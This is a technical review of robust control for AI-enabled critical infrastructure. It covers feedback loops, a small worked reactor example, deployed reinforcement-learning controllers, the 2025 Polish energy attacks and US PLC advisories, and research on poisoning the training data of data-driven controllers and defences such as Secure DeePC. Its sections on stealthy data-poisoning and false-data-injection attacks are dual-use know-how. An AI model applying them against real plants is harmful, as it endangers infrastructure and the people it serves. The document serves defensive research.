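# Robust control of AI-enabled critical infrastructure under cyber-physical attack

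## Infrastructure control, learned controllers and the attacks on them

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that keeps critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water works, heating plants and chemical plants, stable and safe when conditions differ from those the designer assumed. For most of the field's history, these differences came from weather, wear and changing demand. In a cyber-physical attack, someone deliberately interferes with the physical process through the computers, software and networks that run it, which engineers call operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from office IT. Some controllers now learn their control rules from recorded data or from training in a simulator, which gives an attacker something else to alter.

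### The feedback loop

A feedback loop consists of a plant, a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The plant is the physical process, such as a tank, a boiler, a generator or a whole grid. The sensor measures a property of the plant, such as water level. The controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command, and the actuator (a valve, a pump, a power converter) carries the command out. Then the sensor measures again. A slow tank may need one cycle every few seconds, while power electronics need thousands per second. In many plants the controller runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer wired to the sensors and actuators. Operators supervise many PLCs through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings and passes commands back.

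The *state* of a plant is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment and, together with its inputs, determine what it does next. For a water tank, the level may be enough; a generator needs at least its speed and rotor angle. A loop is *stable* if deviations from the target die out or at least stay bounded. To prove stability, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls towards zero as the loop runs. For a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, this quantity is energy. Engineers who find such a function don't need to simulate every possible starting point, because the quantity falls towards zero from all of them and so the state approaches the target.

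A stable plant can still be unsafe, because its pressure can peak high enough to burst a pipe before returning to its target. Designers therefore also fix a *safe set*, the states that the plant must never leave, such as a range of levels, voltages or pressures. *Robust control* means a design that guarantees stability or performance for every disturbance or model error within a stated bound. If an attacker can exceed that bound, the guarantee no longer applies.

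*A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues, 2025) defines *resilience* as a power system's ability to withstand, adapt to and rapidly recover from disruptive events. The review mainly concerns extreme weather, and its remedies include stronger poles, well-placed repair crews and switches that reroute power. A system that is resilient to attack likewise maintains acceptable service while the attack lasts and recovers afterwards. A plant can be resilient without being robust in the strict sense, for instance if it loses a turbine for an hour but keeps the city warm.

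### A running example

One very small plant is enough to make these terms concrete:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

Here k counts time steps, x is the state, u is the command and w is a disturbance. For example, x could be the temperature of a chemical reactor relative to its target, where the reaction releases more heat as it gets hotter. The disturbance never exceeds 0.1 in size, the actuator cannot deliver a command larger than 1, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1.

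Without a controller, u is zero and each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2. With no disturbance, an initial deviation of 0.1 grows to 0.12, then 0.144, and the state is outside the safe set at the thirteenth step. With a steady disturbance of 0.1, a plant that starts exactly on target leaves the safe set at the seventh step.

Now add the controller u = −0.9x. The equation becomes

x(k+1) = 0.3x(k) + w(k)

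so each step shrinks the old deviation to 30% and adds at most 0.1. The contributions of all past disturbances sum to at most 0.1 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + ...) = 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. A plant that starts on target stays within 0.14 of it for good. From the edge of the safe set, at x = 1, the worst case runs 0.4, 0.22, 0.17 and so on towards the same band. The command never exceeds 0.9 inside the safe set, so the actuator's limit does not interfere.

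The square of the state, V = x², is a Lyapunov function. Without disturbances, V drops to 9% of its previous value at every step. Disturbances can stop V from dropping only when |x| is at most 0.1/0.7, so the state ends up in a band around the target rather than exactly on it.

The example also illustrates a robust guarantee. Suppose the engineer knows only that the factor, 1.2 in the example, lies between 0 and 1.8. The same controller still keeps the plant in the safe set, because from any state with |x| ≤ 1 the next deviation is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. This argument fails for factors above 1.8. All of these figures also assume that the controller receives the true x, that its gain is 0.9 and that its command arrives.

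### Where learning enters

In the example, an engineer used a known equation to choose the value 0.9. For a real plant, the equation is often missing or out of date. Data can replace it in four ways, some of which are much more mature than others.

In *direct data-driven control*, engineers compute the controller straight from a recording of the plant's inputs and outputs, without a model. A widely studied version, data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), uses Willems' fundamental lemma: if the plant is linear and the recording is varied enough, every short run the plant could produce is a weighted sum of pieces of the recording. At each step, DeePC looks for the weighted sum that matches the latest measurements and continues in the best way. *A Data-Driven Optimal Control Architecture for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2025) builds on earlier work in which the same group replaced some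 of a converter's control loops with DeePC and obtained fast tracking in simulations and experiments. Computing time is an obstacle. In *Data-driven current control of modular multilevel converter-based HVDC transmission system* (2026), which concerns converters for high-voltage direct-current lines, DeePC took 268 milliseconds per step in MATLAB, more than 5,000 times the 50 microseconds that real-time operation allows. These are test results and do not show that any grid operator relies on the method.

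*Predictive control with a learned model* uses a model fitted to data to forecast the plant's next several steps. The controller picks the best series of commands, applies the first one and starts again. The HVDC study also tested this approach, with a predictor fitted beforehand. The controller reacted faster than DeePC but overshot more. Its optimisation took only 1.15 milliseconds, which was still too slow, though it suits a faster solver that other work has already used on such converters. For grid frequency, *Data-Driven Koopman Predictive Control for Frequency Regulation of Power Systems* (2026) uses a Koopman model, which translates the measurements into a larger set of variables where a nonlinear plant behaves almost linearly. Across the settings tested, it balanced tracking error and control effort better than DeePC.

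How widely learned control is used depends on what counts as learning. In a broad sense it is routine, because process plants have for decades run predictive controllers on simple models that engineers fit to test data. That experience does not cover the newer learned models, and comparisons of methods such as the Koopman study do not show how those models perform in operation.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) produces a policy, a function from measurements to commands, by trial and error. The training program tries commands, scores the results and shifts the policy towards commands that scored well. At ENEOS Materials, a Japanese producer of materials for synthetic rubber, staff used to adjust two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover waste heat. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of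 a chemical plant*, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, explained how a policy took over the job. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy there. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and typed in those they accepted. In early 2022 the policy ran the column for 35 days with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. It has been in routine operation for more than four years, and in its first full year steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control.

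Yokogawa, the automation company that developed the controller with ENEOS, paid for the article, and the 40% figure compares the controller with people turning valves, not with a well-tuned conventional controller. The basic claim of long service still looks solid, because Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS jointly announced the formal adoption three years before the article, after almost a year of field testing. The safeguards around the policy matter as much for security as its performance does. Sakura says that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits confine the policy's commands, the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic trips that stop equipment in a dangerous condition) remain active, and operators can switch the policy off.

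A larger installation followed at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa (2025) and the oil company Aramco announced several coordinated RL controllers that run the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports initial reductions of 10–15% in amine (the absorbing chemical) and steam use and about 5% in power use. These are early figures from the supplier's side, and detailed evaluation was still under way. As at ENEOS, the controllers were trained in a simulator and the existing control system kept its safety functions.

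Buildings offer a few more cases. *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) cites a deployment by Luo and colleagues in the cooling systems of two large commercial buildings, with reported electricity savings of 9–13%. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), however, cites Wang and Hong's finding that only 11% of the RL studies they reviewed had reached a real building. That paper also describes a policy that Silvestri and colleagues took from simulation to a real building. In simulation, it held temperatures as well as an ideal predictive controller but used 29% more energy, so RL is not automatically the better choice where a good model exists.

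Outside the showcase plants, industrial RL also seems to be studied mostly in simulation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a real deployment, but the comparable studies it lists on cooling systems and industrial parks used only simulation. For power grids, traffic control and smart factories, two surveys cited in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) concluded that deployment remains a major challenge and that most work relies on simulated data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that field applications outside games, language models and robotics are rare and that few are well documented. RL therefore controls some real process plants and buildings, but its use on the grid is still mostly simulated.

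*AI agents that set gains or targets* work one level higher. Such an agent, for example a program built on a language model, would keep the rule u = −0.9x but change the 0.9, or move the target from 0 to 0.3. The inner loop can then be simple and fully verified, yet depend on numbers set by unverified software. Yokogawa also uses the word "agents" in its announcements, but for RL controllers that act on the process directly. In the accounts above, no operator describes a language-model agent that sets gains or targets, and whether any plant runs one is an open question.

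### Points of attack

The guarantees for the small plant hold as long as every value in the control loop is what the designer assumes it is. An attacker can break that assumption in five places.

| Point of attack | What the attacker alters | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The records from which engineers compute a controller or model (data poisoning) | Records that make 1.2 look like 0.5 lead to a gain of 0.2; deviations then no longer shrink, and disturbances pile up |
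| Model and settings | The deployed rule, its gain, target or limits | With a gain of 0.1 in place of 0.9, deviations grow by 10% per step |
| Measurements | The readings on their way to the controller (false data injection) | A reading that is 0.7 too high drives the true state to about −0.9, where ordinary disturbances can push it out of the safe set |
| Commands | The command on its way to the actuator (also false data injection) | A command stuck at +1 takes the state from 0 to about 1 in one step and to about 2.2 in two |
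| Communication | Whether readings and commands arrive at all (denial of service) | Without commands, a plant that was within its 0.14 band can leave the safe set at the fifth step |

The attack on training data works only against learned controllers, but the other four threaten any controller. Attacks on measurements can also be stealthy, meaning that the attacker keeps the monitored signals within the detector's limits. Tampering with the settings is harder to notice in a learned controller. An engineer who finds 0.1 where the design document has 0.9 knows that something is wrong, but a neural network may have many thousands of such numbers, and no one can judge them by reading.

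The attacks also differ in timing. To block commands, an attacker has to be present while the plant is running. An attacker who poisoned the training data may have left months earlier, because the controller will still behave as it was trained to.

### Recent incidents

On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, published its findings a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Every farm had a combined firewall and remote-access gateway that allowed logins from the internet without a second factor. The attackers may have reused a password from another site or exploited an old software flaw, but CERT Polska could not determine which because the attackers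 had reset the gateways, erasing most of the evidence. Much of the equipment behind the gateways accepted default passwords.

The attackers then disabled the units that connect each farm to the grid operator. This was an attack on communication in the table's terms, because the operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, though they kept generating power. CERT Polska notes that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, but that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had gone offline. At the large heat and power plant, the attackers had been inside the network for months, but security software stopped their data-wiping program.

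A smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, fared worse. Its staff first blamed a contractor's mistake, and the investigation took more than three months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion back to one of the wind farms. From there the attackers entered a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with its sites. A misconfiguration allowed any device on this network to contact any other, and a controller at the heating plant still had its default password. The attackers used this controller to reach the plant's Siemens PLCs, which they stopped and locked with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Operators reset the PLCs and reloaded the control programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

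The private mobile network is the most instructive detail for control theory because many of the field's guarantees assume a *protected channel*, meaning a sensor, link or data store that the attacker cannot reach. Most engineers would have counted a closed network managed by the grid operator as one. CERT Polska found that the same configuration is common in Poland and now advises plants to treat such networks as untrusted.

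CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute them, with moderate confidence, to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

In the United States, attackers have gone further and altered the control logic itself. FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other bodies, describes intrusions into badly configured PLCs that were reachable from the internet. At one victim, the attackers loaded a program that kept the ordinary functions running but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits. The agencies also found disabled alarms and shutdown logic, and falsified data on operators' screens. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss. These attacks are much closer than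 the Polish case to those that theorists model, because the loop kept running under altered rules while its operators received false information.

In August 2026, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued jointly with four other US agencies, warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against this widely used family of PLCs. The attackers look for devices that face the internet and run outdated software or have default or minimal login protection. The agencies describe reconnaissance and the development of capabilities, not damage already done, but they judge that AI greatly reduces the skill and time such an attack requires. The PLC models at risk include those that attackers stopped in the small Polish plant, as well as Siemens' safety controllers. If a plant counts on its safety systems to catch a learned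 controller's errors, the same intruder may therefore be able to reach both.

None of these official accounts describes an attack on a learned controller. The devices attacked ran conventional logic or passed data along. Few learned controllers are in service, so attackers have had few to find. Such an attack may also have happened without being recorded or recognised. The Polish investigators repeatedly found that the attackers, or the repairs, had erased logs, and staff at the smaller heating plant mistook an attack for a contractor's error even though their turbine had stopped. An attack that altered a policy's training data might be harder to notice, because the policy might stop nothing and only control the plant a little worse than it should.

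## When the training data have been altered

The damage that altered records can do depends on how the designer uses them to build a controller. Direct data-driven control builds the controller from the records without first fitting a model of the plant, so anyone who can change the records can change the plant behavior that the controller is designed for.

### From a recording to a controller

Suppose an engineer does not know the equation of the small reactor and runs a brief experiment on it, with no disturbances. The reactor starts on target. The engineer sends the commands 0.5, −0.1 and −0.6 and records the states 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The recording breaks down into three one-step pieces:

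| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Command | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Next state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Because the plant is linear, it could also produce any weighted sum of these pieces. To find out what a command of −1 does when the state is 1, the engineer adds −1.6 times piece 1 to twice piece 2. The weighted states add up to 1, the commands to −1 and the next states to 0.2. The equation also gives 0.2, but this calculation does not use the factor 1.2.

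Engineers arrange longer pieces in a *Hankel matrix*. In a Hankel matrix of depth L, every column holds L consecutive samples, and each column starts one sample later than its neighbour on the left. For the three commands, the Hankel matrix of depth 2 is

```
 0.5   −0.1
−0.1   −0.6
```

A recording that does not vary is useless for this purpose. If the engineer had held the reactor at 0.5 with a constant command of −0.1, every piece would be the same. A factor of 1.2 would fit that recording, but so would a factor of 1 in a plant where the command has no effect. Control theorists therefore require *persistent excitation*. An input is persistently exciting of order L if no row of its depth-L Hankel matrix is a weighted sum of the other rows. The three commands above meet this condition for order 2, but the constant command does not because its two rows are identical. For a plant with one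 input, persistent excitation of order L requires at least 2L − 1 samples.

Willems' fundamental lemma states how much excitation is enough for a linear plant with n states that is controllable, meaning that commands can steer it to any state. If the recorded input is persistently exciting of order n + L, the recorded pieces of length L can be combined to give every run of that length the plant could produce. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) states the lemma as a count. Specifying a run takes n numbers for the starting state and mL for the commands of m inputs over L steps, and a sufficiently excited recording contains exactly n + mL independent pieces. The reactor has one state and one input, so for one-step runs it is enough that the input is persistently exciting of order 2, which takes at least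 three commands.

Most plants have no sensor for every part of the state, so DeePC relies on recent history instead. It splits each column of the Hankel matrices into a past part and a future part. Let P be the matrix of all past parts, F the matrix of all future parts, and h the commands and measurements of the last few steps. At every step the controller solves this problem:

choose g to minimise J(Fg), subject to Pg = h and Fg within its limits

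The vector g holds the weights. The condition Pg = h makes the weighted sum match the plant's most recent behavior, and Fg then forecasts the coming commands and outputs. The cost J sums the weighted squared distances of outputs and commands from their targets over the future steps. The controller applies the first command, or the first few, and then solves the problem again with an updated h.

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) gives the conditions under which DeePC sends the same commands as predictive control with an exact model. The plant must be linear, controllable and observable, meaning that sensor readings over several steps determine its state. The past part must cover at least n steps, and the recorded input must be persistently exciting of order n plus the lengths of both parts. But P and F contain only recordings, so an attacker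 who can write to the data store can change the forecast.

### How altered records mislead a design

If someone changes the stored states of the reactor so that the factor 1.2 looks like 0.1, a designer who wants to remove any deviation in one step will pick u = −0.1x, because 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. On the real reactor, this controller lets the deviation grow by 10% a step. With no disturbance, a state that starts at 0.1 leaves the safe set at the twenty-fifth step. With a steady disturbance of 0.1, a reactor that starts on target leaves at the eighth step, only one step later than with no controller.

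DeePC would make the same mistake. Suppose the state is at x = 1, the edge of the safe set, and the controller has no penalty on effort. With clean records, it sends an input of −1 and brings the state down to 0.2. With the altered records, it sends −0.1 and the state rises to 1.1.

The altered records can look normal, because a reactor with a factor of 0.1 could exist and the records are consistent with one. The new controller will pass however often the designer tests it against them. The problem shows only when the loop runs and the sensor reads 1.1, where the design predicted a next state of 0.

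### What the attack studies found

Researchers have studied this kind of attack for less than a decade. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) showed that changing only the recorded rewards could make a learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choosing. One of its two victims was a standard linear-quadratic controller, which trades off deviation against effort. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (King, Do and Chen, 2023) achieved much the same result by altering the state data from a simulated four-state system. In both papers, the learner fits a model before computing a policy. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, describe their work as the first analysis of poisoning against data-driven control. Given the 2019 paper, that claim seems fair only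 for methods that compute a controller directly from data, without fitting a model.

Russo and Proutiere attacked virtual reference feedback tuning, an older method than DeePC. The designer specifies how the finished loop should respond, and the method computes the controller parameters that would have come closest to that response on the recorded data. The plant was a simulated flexible transmission, a common benchmark, with 512 recorded samples. Russo and Proutiere measured the corruption by its overall size relative to the recorded signal. When the recorded input was a persistently exciting random signal, the following shares of 512 simulated runs ended with an unstable loop:

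| Change to recorded inputs | Outputs changed by 1% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5% | 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 34.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 1.75% | 54.7% | 84.2% | 88.9% |

Random noise on the inputs, even at 20%, hardly affected performance. Changes tailored to the plant caused the damage, and a controller that copes well with ordinary sensor noise may still fail against them.

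Russo and Proutiere recommend a strict integrity check on the recorded inputs, based on the top row of the table. This is easy to do because the operator chose those inputs and can keep a separate copy. However, later work shows that the advice holds only for small changes to the outputs.

The results on excitation are harder to interpret. In theory, a richer input should help the defender, because the attacker then needs larger changes to move the controller's parameters. Yet in most settings with altered inputs, the richer input led to more unstable loops than a short pulse did. The pulse results were also erratic. At 20% input corruption, the share of unstable loops fell from 47% to under 2% as output corruption grew. One likely reason is that the simulated attacker tried to worsen the designer's fit to the data, not to destabilize the loop directly. The experiment does not show whether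 informative data help the attacker.

*Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers* (Anand, 2025) considers an attacker who can read the data but alter only the measurements, and who has no model of the plant. The operator's detector raises an alarm when the recorded states are too large for the inputs that produced them. On a simulated three-state plant with 16 samples, the attack stayed below the alarm threshold and made an unstable controller a possible result of the design procedure. The procedure has many valid solutions, so the operator could still have obtained a stable one.

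In a second simulation, Anand targeted performance, measured by the H2 cost, which captures how strongly random disturbances affect the plant and its actuators. The cost rose from 61.7 for the best controller to 244.5, about four times as much, while the attack again stayed below the threshold. An operator would find this harder to recognise than instability, because the plant keeps running, though badly.

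Anand also discusses a defence. An operator who knows that the plant is linear and how many states it has can check whether the records contain the expected number of independent rows. A careless attack would fail this check. Anand suggests choosing inputs for which any constant offset in the measurements would fail it too, but the supporting theorem proves less than this. A direct calculation shows that, for such inputs, at most one size of offset fails the check.

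In April 2026, Digge and colleagues described an attack that alters the data so that every linear feedback gain that stabilises the plant the data describe destabilises the real one. The attacker does not need to know the plant or the design method, and leaves the recorded inputs untouched. In a simulation of a batch reactor with four states, using 15 samples, the design software found a controller that looked stable, but the simulated reactor diverged. The attack also succeeded when they added moderate noise.

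Such a strong result requires a very large corruption. Digge and colleagues shift the apparent dynamics of the plant by at least 2. In the running example, a gain stabilises the reactor if the resulting factor lies between −1 and 1, a range two units wide. Records that make 1.2 look like 0.1 shift the factor by 1.1, so some gains still stabilise both the apparent reactor and the real one. The original u = −0.9x does so, with an apparent factor of −0.8 and a real factor of 0.3. With a shift of 2, no gain stabilises both. Digge and colleagues prove that smaller shifts of the same kind always leave the designer some controller that works, although they suspect that more selective changes could achieve the same result with less corruption.

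The size of the corruption also weakens the claim that the attack is hard to detect. In the simulation, the altered states grew exponentially and soon differed greatly from the true ones. Digge and colleagues consider the attack stealthy because the design software still returned a solution. An engineer who knew what temperatures and concentrations the reactor can reach would probably have rejected the data.

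Digge and colleagues argue that direct methods are especially exposed because they skip fitting a model, a step at which engineers could notice something strange. However, the learners that Ma and King attacked did fit models, and the attacks still succeeded. A fitted model helps when someone inspects it and already has an idea, from a source other than the data, of what it should be.

All of these results come from simulations of small linear plants in which the attacker could read the data before changing them. They establish that the weakness exists and roughly how large the changes must be to exploit it, but not how often such an attack would succeed against a working plant, where engineers would typically compare a new controller with the old one before trusting it.

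### What the records alone cannot prove

Shinohara and colleagues asked what any detector or design method could achieve. They assumed a linear plant without noise. The operator keeps the recorded inputs and some of the recorded outputs in protected storage. The other outputs are unprotected, and the attacker can change any of their values by any amount. The operator knows which data are protected but not whether anyone has altered the rest.

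**Nobody can certify that the records are clean.** Shinohara and colleagues prove, in their first proposition, that a clean dataset from one plant can be identical to a poisoned dataset from another. Suppose the small reactor also has a pressure gauge, and that its temperature records are protected but its pressure records are not. In reactor A, the gauge reads half the temperature deviation, and the records are unaltered. In reactor B, the gauge reads 1.5 times the temperature deviation, but an attacker has subtracted the temperature deviation from each stored pressure reading. Both operators find the same numbers in storage, so a detector that uses them must either miss the attack on B or raise a false alarm for A.

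A detector can still catch a clumsy attacker who leaves contradictory records. But the proposition rules out a guarantee of detection, so when a detector finds nothing, the operator cannot conclude that the data are unaltered.

Knowing that the attacker reached only a few channels does not help the operator, who must use records the attacker may have altered to learn how each sensor relates to the state. In control with a known model, the engineer already knows these relations and can use spare sensors to expose a false one.

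**Unprotected data cannot improve a worst-case guarantee.** Shinohara and colleagues argue this in two propositions, starting with the set of all plants that fit the data. A plant that fits the protected records but disagrees with the unprotected ones cannot be ruled out, because an attack could account for the entire disagreement. The unprotected records therefore leave the set of possible plants unchanged.

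The second step compares a designer who uses all the data with one who uses only the protected part. Each wants the best worst-case result over every plant that fits their data and every possible attack. The first designer can do at least as well as the second by ignoring the unprotected records, but can do no better, because the attacker could have overwritten those records with zeros. Discarding the unprotected data therefore doesn't worsen the best achievable worst-case result.

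In the running example, the only records are the commands and the state x. If x is in unprotected storage, the data cannot rule out any factor, including 1.2 and −1.2. No fixed gain can stabilise both a plant with the factor 1.2 and one with −1.2, so no fixed gain is guaranteed to stabilise the actual plant.

The result depends heavily on the worst-case standard. An operator who believes the data store is probably clean and can accept a small risk may do much better on average by using all the data. That could be sensible for a pump in an office building, but it would be harder to defend for a plant where one failure injures people. The argument does not assume linearity, so it applies equally to a neural network or a simulator built from plant data, as long as the attacker can change the records without limit.

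**Hard limits on unprotected outputs cannot be certified.** Suppose the pressure deviation must never exceed 0.6. A controller that keeps the temperature deviation within 1 keeps the pressure deviation within 0.5 in reactor A, but in reactor B it can reach 1.5. Since the stored data fit both reactors, no design based on those data alone can guarantee the limit. Shinohara and colleagues prove their fourth proposition by making the gauge depend so strongly on temperature that the hypothetical plant exceeds its limit as soon as the controller starts. The proof requires only one protected output to be nonzero at that moment.

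The real plant may well be reactor A, which is safe, but the operator cannot prove it from the stored data. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that every output with a hard safety limit belongs in protected storage, and they suggest encryption, authentication and physical security to protect it. However, operators can be wrong about what is protected, as they were about the private mobile network in the Polish attack.

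### Secure DeePC

The impossibility results concern the stored records alone. Shinohara and colleagues propose a two-phase method, Secure DeePC, that uses new data from the running plant to repair those records.

In Phase I the controller runs DeePC on the protected records only, since the unprotected ones cannot improve the guarantee. It enforces limits on the commands and the protected outputs, but not on the other outputs. It also adds a small random signal to each command to make the live input persistently exciting, and keeps the planned commands far enough inside the actuator's limits to leave room for this signal.

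Once the live input is exciting enough, the controller learns how the unprotected outputs depend on recent commands and protected outputs. Such a relation exists if the protected outputs make the plant observable, because they then determine the state, and the state determines every other output. In reactor A, for example, live data would show that

pressure now = 0.6 × last temperature + 0.5 × last command

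where both temperature and pressure are deviations from target. In reactor B, the two numbers would be 1.8 and 1.5. The controller applies the relation to the stored temperatures and commands, all of them protected, and so reconstructs what the stored pressures should have been. The difference between stored and reconstructed values is the attack. In reactor B, it would reveal exactly what the attacker subtracted. This does not contradict the first proposition, since the operator now has clean evidence from outside the store.

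Phase II runs ordinary DeePC on the repaired records and enforces all limits. The repair loses only the first few samples, because the records contain too little history to repair them. Shinohara and colleagues prove that the controller then performs exactly as well as predictive control with a perfect model, and that it reaches this point in finite time with probability 1. The proof requires the optimisation problem to have a solution at the switch and at every later step.

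They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller balances by pushing a cart. The dataset had 120 samples of cart position, rod angle and cart velocity. The position and angle records were protected, but the velocity records contained corruption as large as the position readings. A version of standard DeePC adapted to noisy data diverged in all 20 trials. DeePC using only the protected records followed its targets well but exceeded the velocity limit at about 5 and 15 seconds. Secure DeePC slightly exceeded the limit at the start but stayed within every limit once it had repaired the data. Their formula gives a maximum first-phase length of 39 steps for this pendulum, or just under four seconds.

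The early violation follows from the design, because the controller has no trustworthy velocity data during Phase I and so cannot enforce a velocity limit. This hardly matters for a pendulum, but a pressure limit that protects a vessel must hold at all times. A plant with such a limit would need to protect the record from the start or have an independent safeguard until the repair is complete.

The most demanding assumption is that live measurements are clean. An attacker who can write to a historical database may well be able to reach the live network too, and the intruders described in the 2026 advisory on US infrastructure falsified what operators saw. If live pressure readings were false, the controller would learn a false relation and then alter good records to match it. Shinohara and colleagues leave attacks on both stored and live data to future work. The assumption is most plausible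 where the recorded data passed through many systems, such as a contractor's laptop or a cloud store, while the live sensors are wired directly to the controller.

The proof also assumes noise-free data, because with noise the controller learns only an approximation of the relation between outputs. In the simulation, the random signal was no larger than 0.0001, while the force limit was 5. Sensor noise on a real plant would probably hide the response to such a small signal, so the controller would have to use a larger one or wait longer. Ordinary changes could also be mistaken for an attack. For example, if a technician recalibrated the pressure gauge after the recording, the stored values would differ from the reconstructed ones.

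### If the attacker is weaker

The attacker in these proofs knows the plant completely and can write anything into the unprotected stores. Shinohara and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. Assuming a weaker attacker restores some guarantees, but the most obvious ways of weakening it achieve little.

Keeping knowledge of the plant from the attacker hardly helps the defender, because the attacks by Anand and by Digge and colleagues need no model of it. In the example of the two reactors, the attacker needs to read only the stored temperatures. Limiting the number of altered channels does not restore the guarantee either, for the reason already given.

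Knowing that part of the data is clean helps a great deal. Shinohara and colleagues report from their earlier work that a long enough stretch of untouched records makes it possible to detect attacks and identify the affected channels. In the running example, suppose the operator knows that the three commands and four states at the start of this section are genuine. Without noise, those values fix the factor at 1.2, so any later record that implies 0.1 must be false.

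The clean stretch of data has to be informative as well as long. A year of genuine data would not be enough if the plant never moved from its target. The operator must also know which stretch is clean, and cannot work this out from the records alone. As a simple precaution, the operator can make one recording when the plant is commissioned, with inputs varied enough to show how the plant responds, and keep a copy where nobody can change it.

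An attacker who can only delete records is much weaker than one who can alter them. The designer can see where records are missing and work with the rest, but nothing in the data marks an altered value.

A limit on the size of the corruption also helps, because it shrinks the set of plants that could have produced the records. A designer who can justify such a limit can look for a single controller that works for every plant still in the set. In Russo and Proutiere's experiments, changes of up to 5.7% to the outputs alone almost never produced an unstable loop, but that result covers only one plant and one kind of attack.

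Physical knowledge can supply such a limit even if the attacker has altered every record. For example, the robust guarantee for u = −0.9x holds whatever the database contains, provided the engineer's range for the factor comes from the reactor's chemistry.

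## Designing one controller for every system the data allow

Robust design starts from a stated limit, called the attack bound, on how far an attacker has altered the records. It requires one controller to stabilise every plant that fits the records within that bound. If the bound is correct, the real plant is one of these, so the controller is guaranteed to stabilise it even though nobody knows which one it is.

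### The plants that fit the records

The *consistency set* contains every plant that could have produced the recorded data. In *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) call data *informative* for a goal if one controller achieves that goal for every plant in the set. Data can be informative even when more than one plant could have produced them.

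Take the recording of the small reactor, with commands 0.5, −0.1 and −0.6 and states 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Suppose an attacker has changed the third state to 0.45. The engineer does not know this, but allows every recorded step to miss the plant's equation by up to 0.1. For an unknown factor a, the second and third steps require

|0.45 − (0.5a − 0.1)| ≤ 0.1

|0 − (0.45a − 0.6)| ≤ 0.1

The first step does not constrain a, because the reactor started on target. The second step allows factors from 0.9 to 1.3, and the third allows factors from about 1.11 to 1.56. Only factors between about 1.11 and 1.3 fit both, and the true factor of 1.2 is among them. More records can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it. If no factor fitted all the records, the engineer would know that the bound was wrong, but finding factors that fit does not prove that the bound is right.

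One controller can cover every system in the set only if the set is narrow enough. Suppose the learned factor is wrong by at most d, and the engineer sets the gain equal to the learned factor. The command then cancels everything except the error, so each step multiplies the deviation by at most d. Deviations are certain to shrink to zero only if d is below 1.

No other gain does better. The possible growth factors cover a range 2d wide, and changing the gain shifts this range without narrowing it. For every plant in the set to be stable, the whole range must lie strictly between −1 and 1, which is impossible once d reaches 1. This limit is half the shift of 2 in the apparent dynamics that the attack by Digge and colleagues needed to defeat every gain, because a designer who knows only the size of the error must allow for the real plant lying on either side of the learned one.

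Safety limits d more tightly than stability does. From the edge of the safe set, the next deviation can be as large as d + 0.1, so d may be at most 0.9. The earlier guarantee for factors between 0 and 1.8 is the case where the learned factor and d are both 0.9. Because the actuator's commands can be no larger than 1, no controller can guarantee that a reactor at the edge of the safe set will stay in the set if the factor is above 1.9.

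### One Lyapunov function for the whole set

A consistency set usually contains infinitely many plants, so the designer cannot check them one by one and instead looks for one gain that makes one Lyapunov function decrease for every plant in the set. For the reactor, V = x² works whenever d is below 1. For a plant with several states, the usual choice is V = xᵀP⁻¹x, a bowl whose shape depends on the matrix P.

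This search can be solved by writing it as a *linear matrix inequality* (LMI), which requires a symmetric matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns to be positive definite. A matrix M is positive definite if zᵀMz > 0 for every nonzero vector z. Any weighted average of two solutions to an LMI is also a solution, so the search can't get stuck before reaching a solution if one exists, and standard software can find one or determine that there is none.

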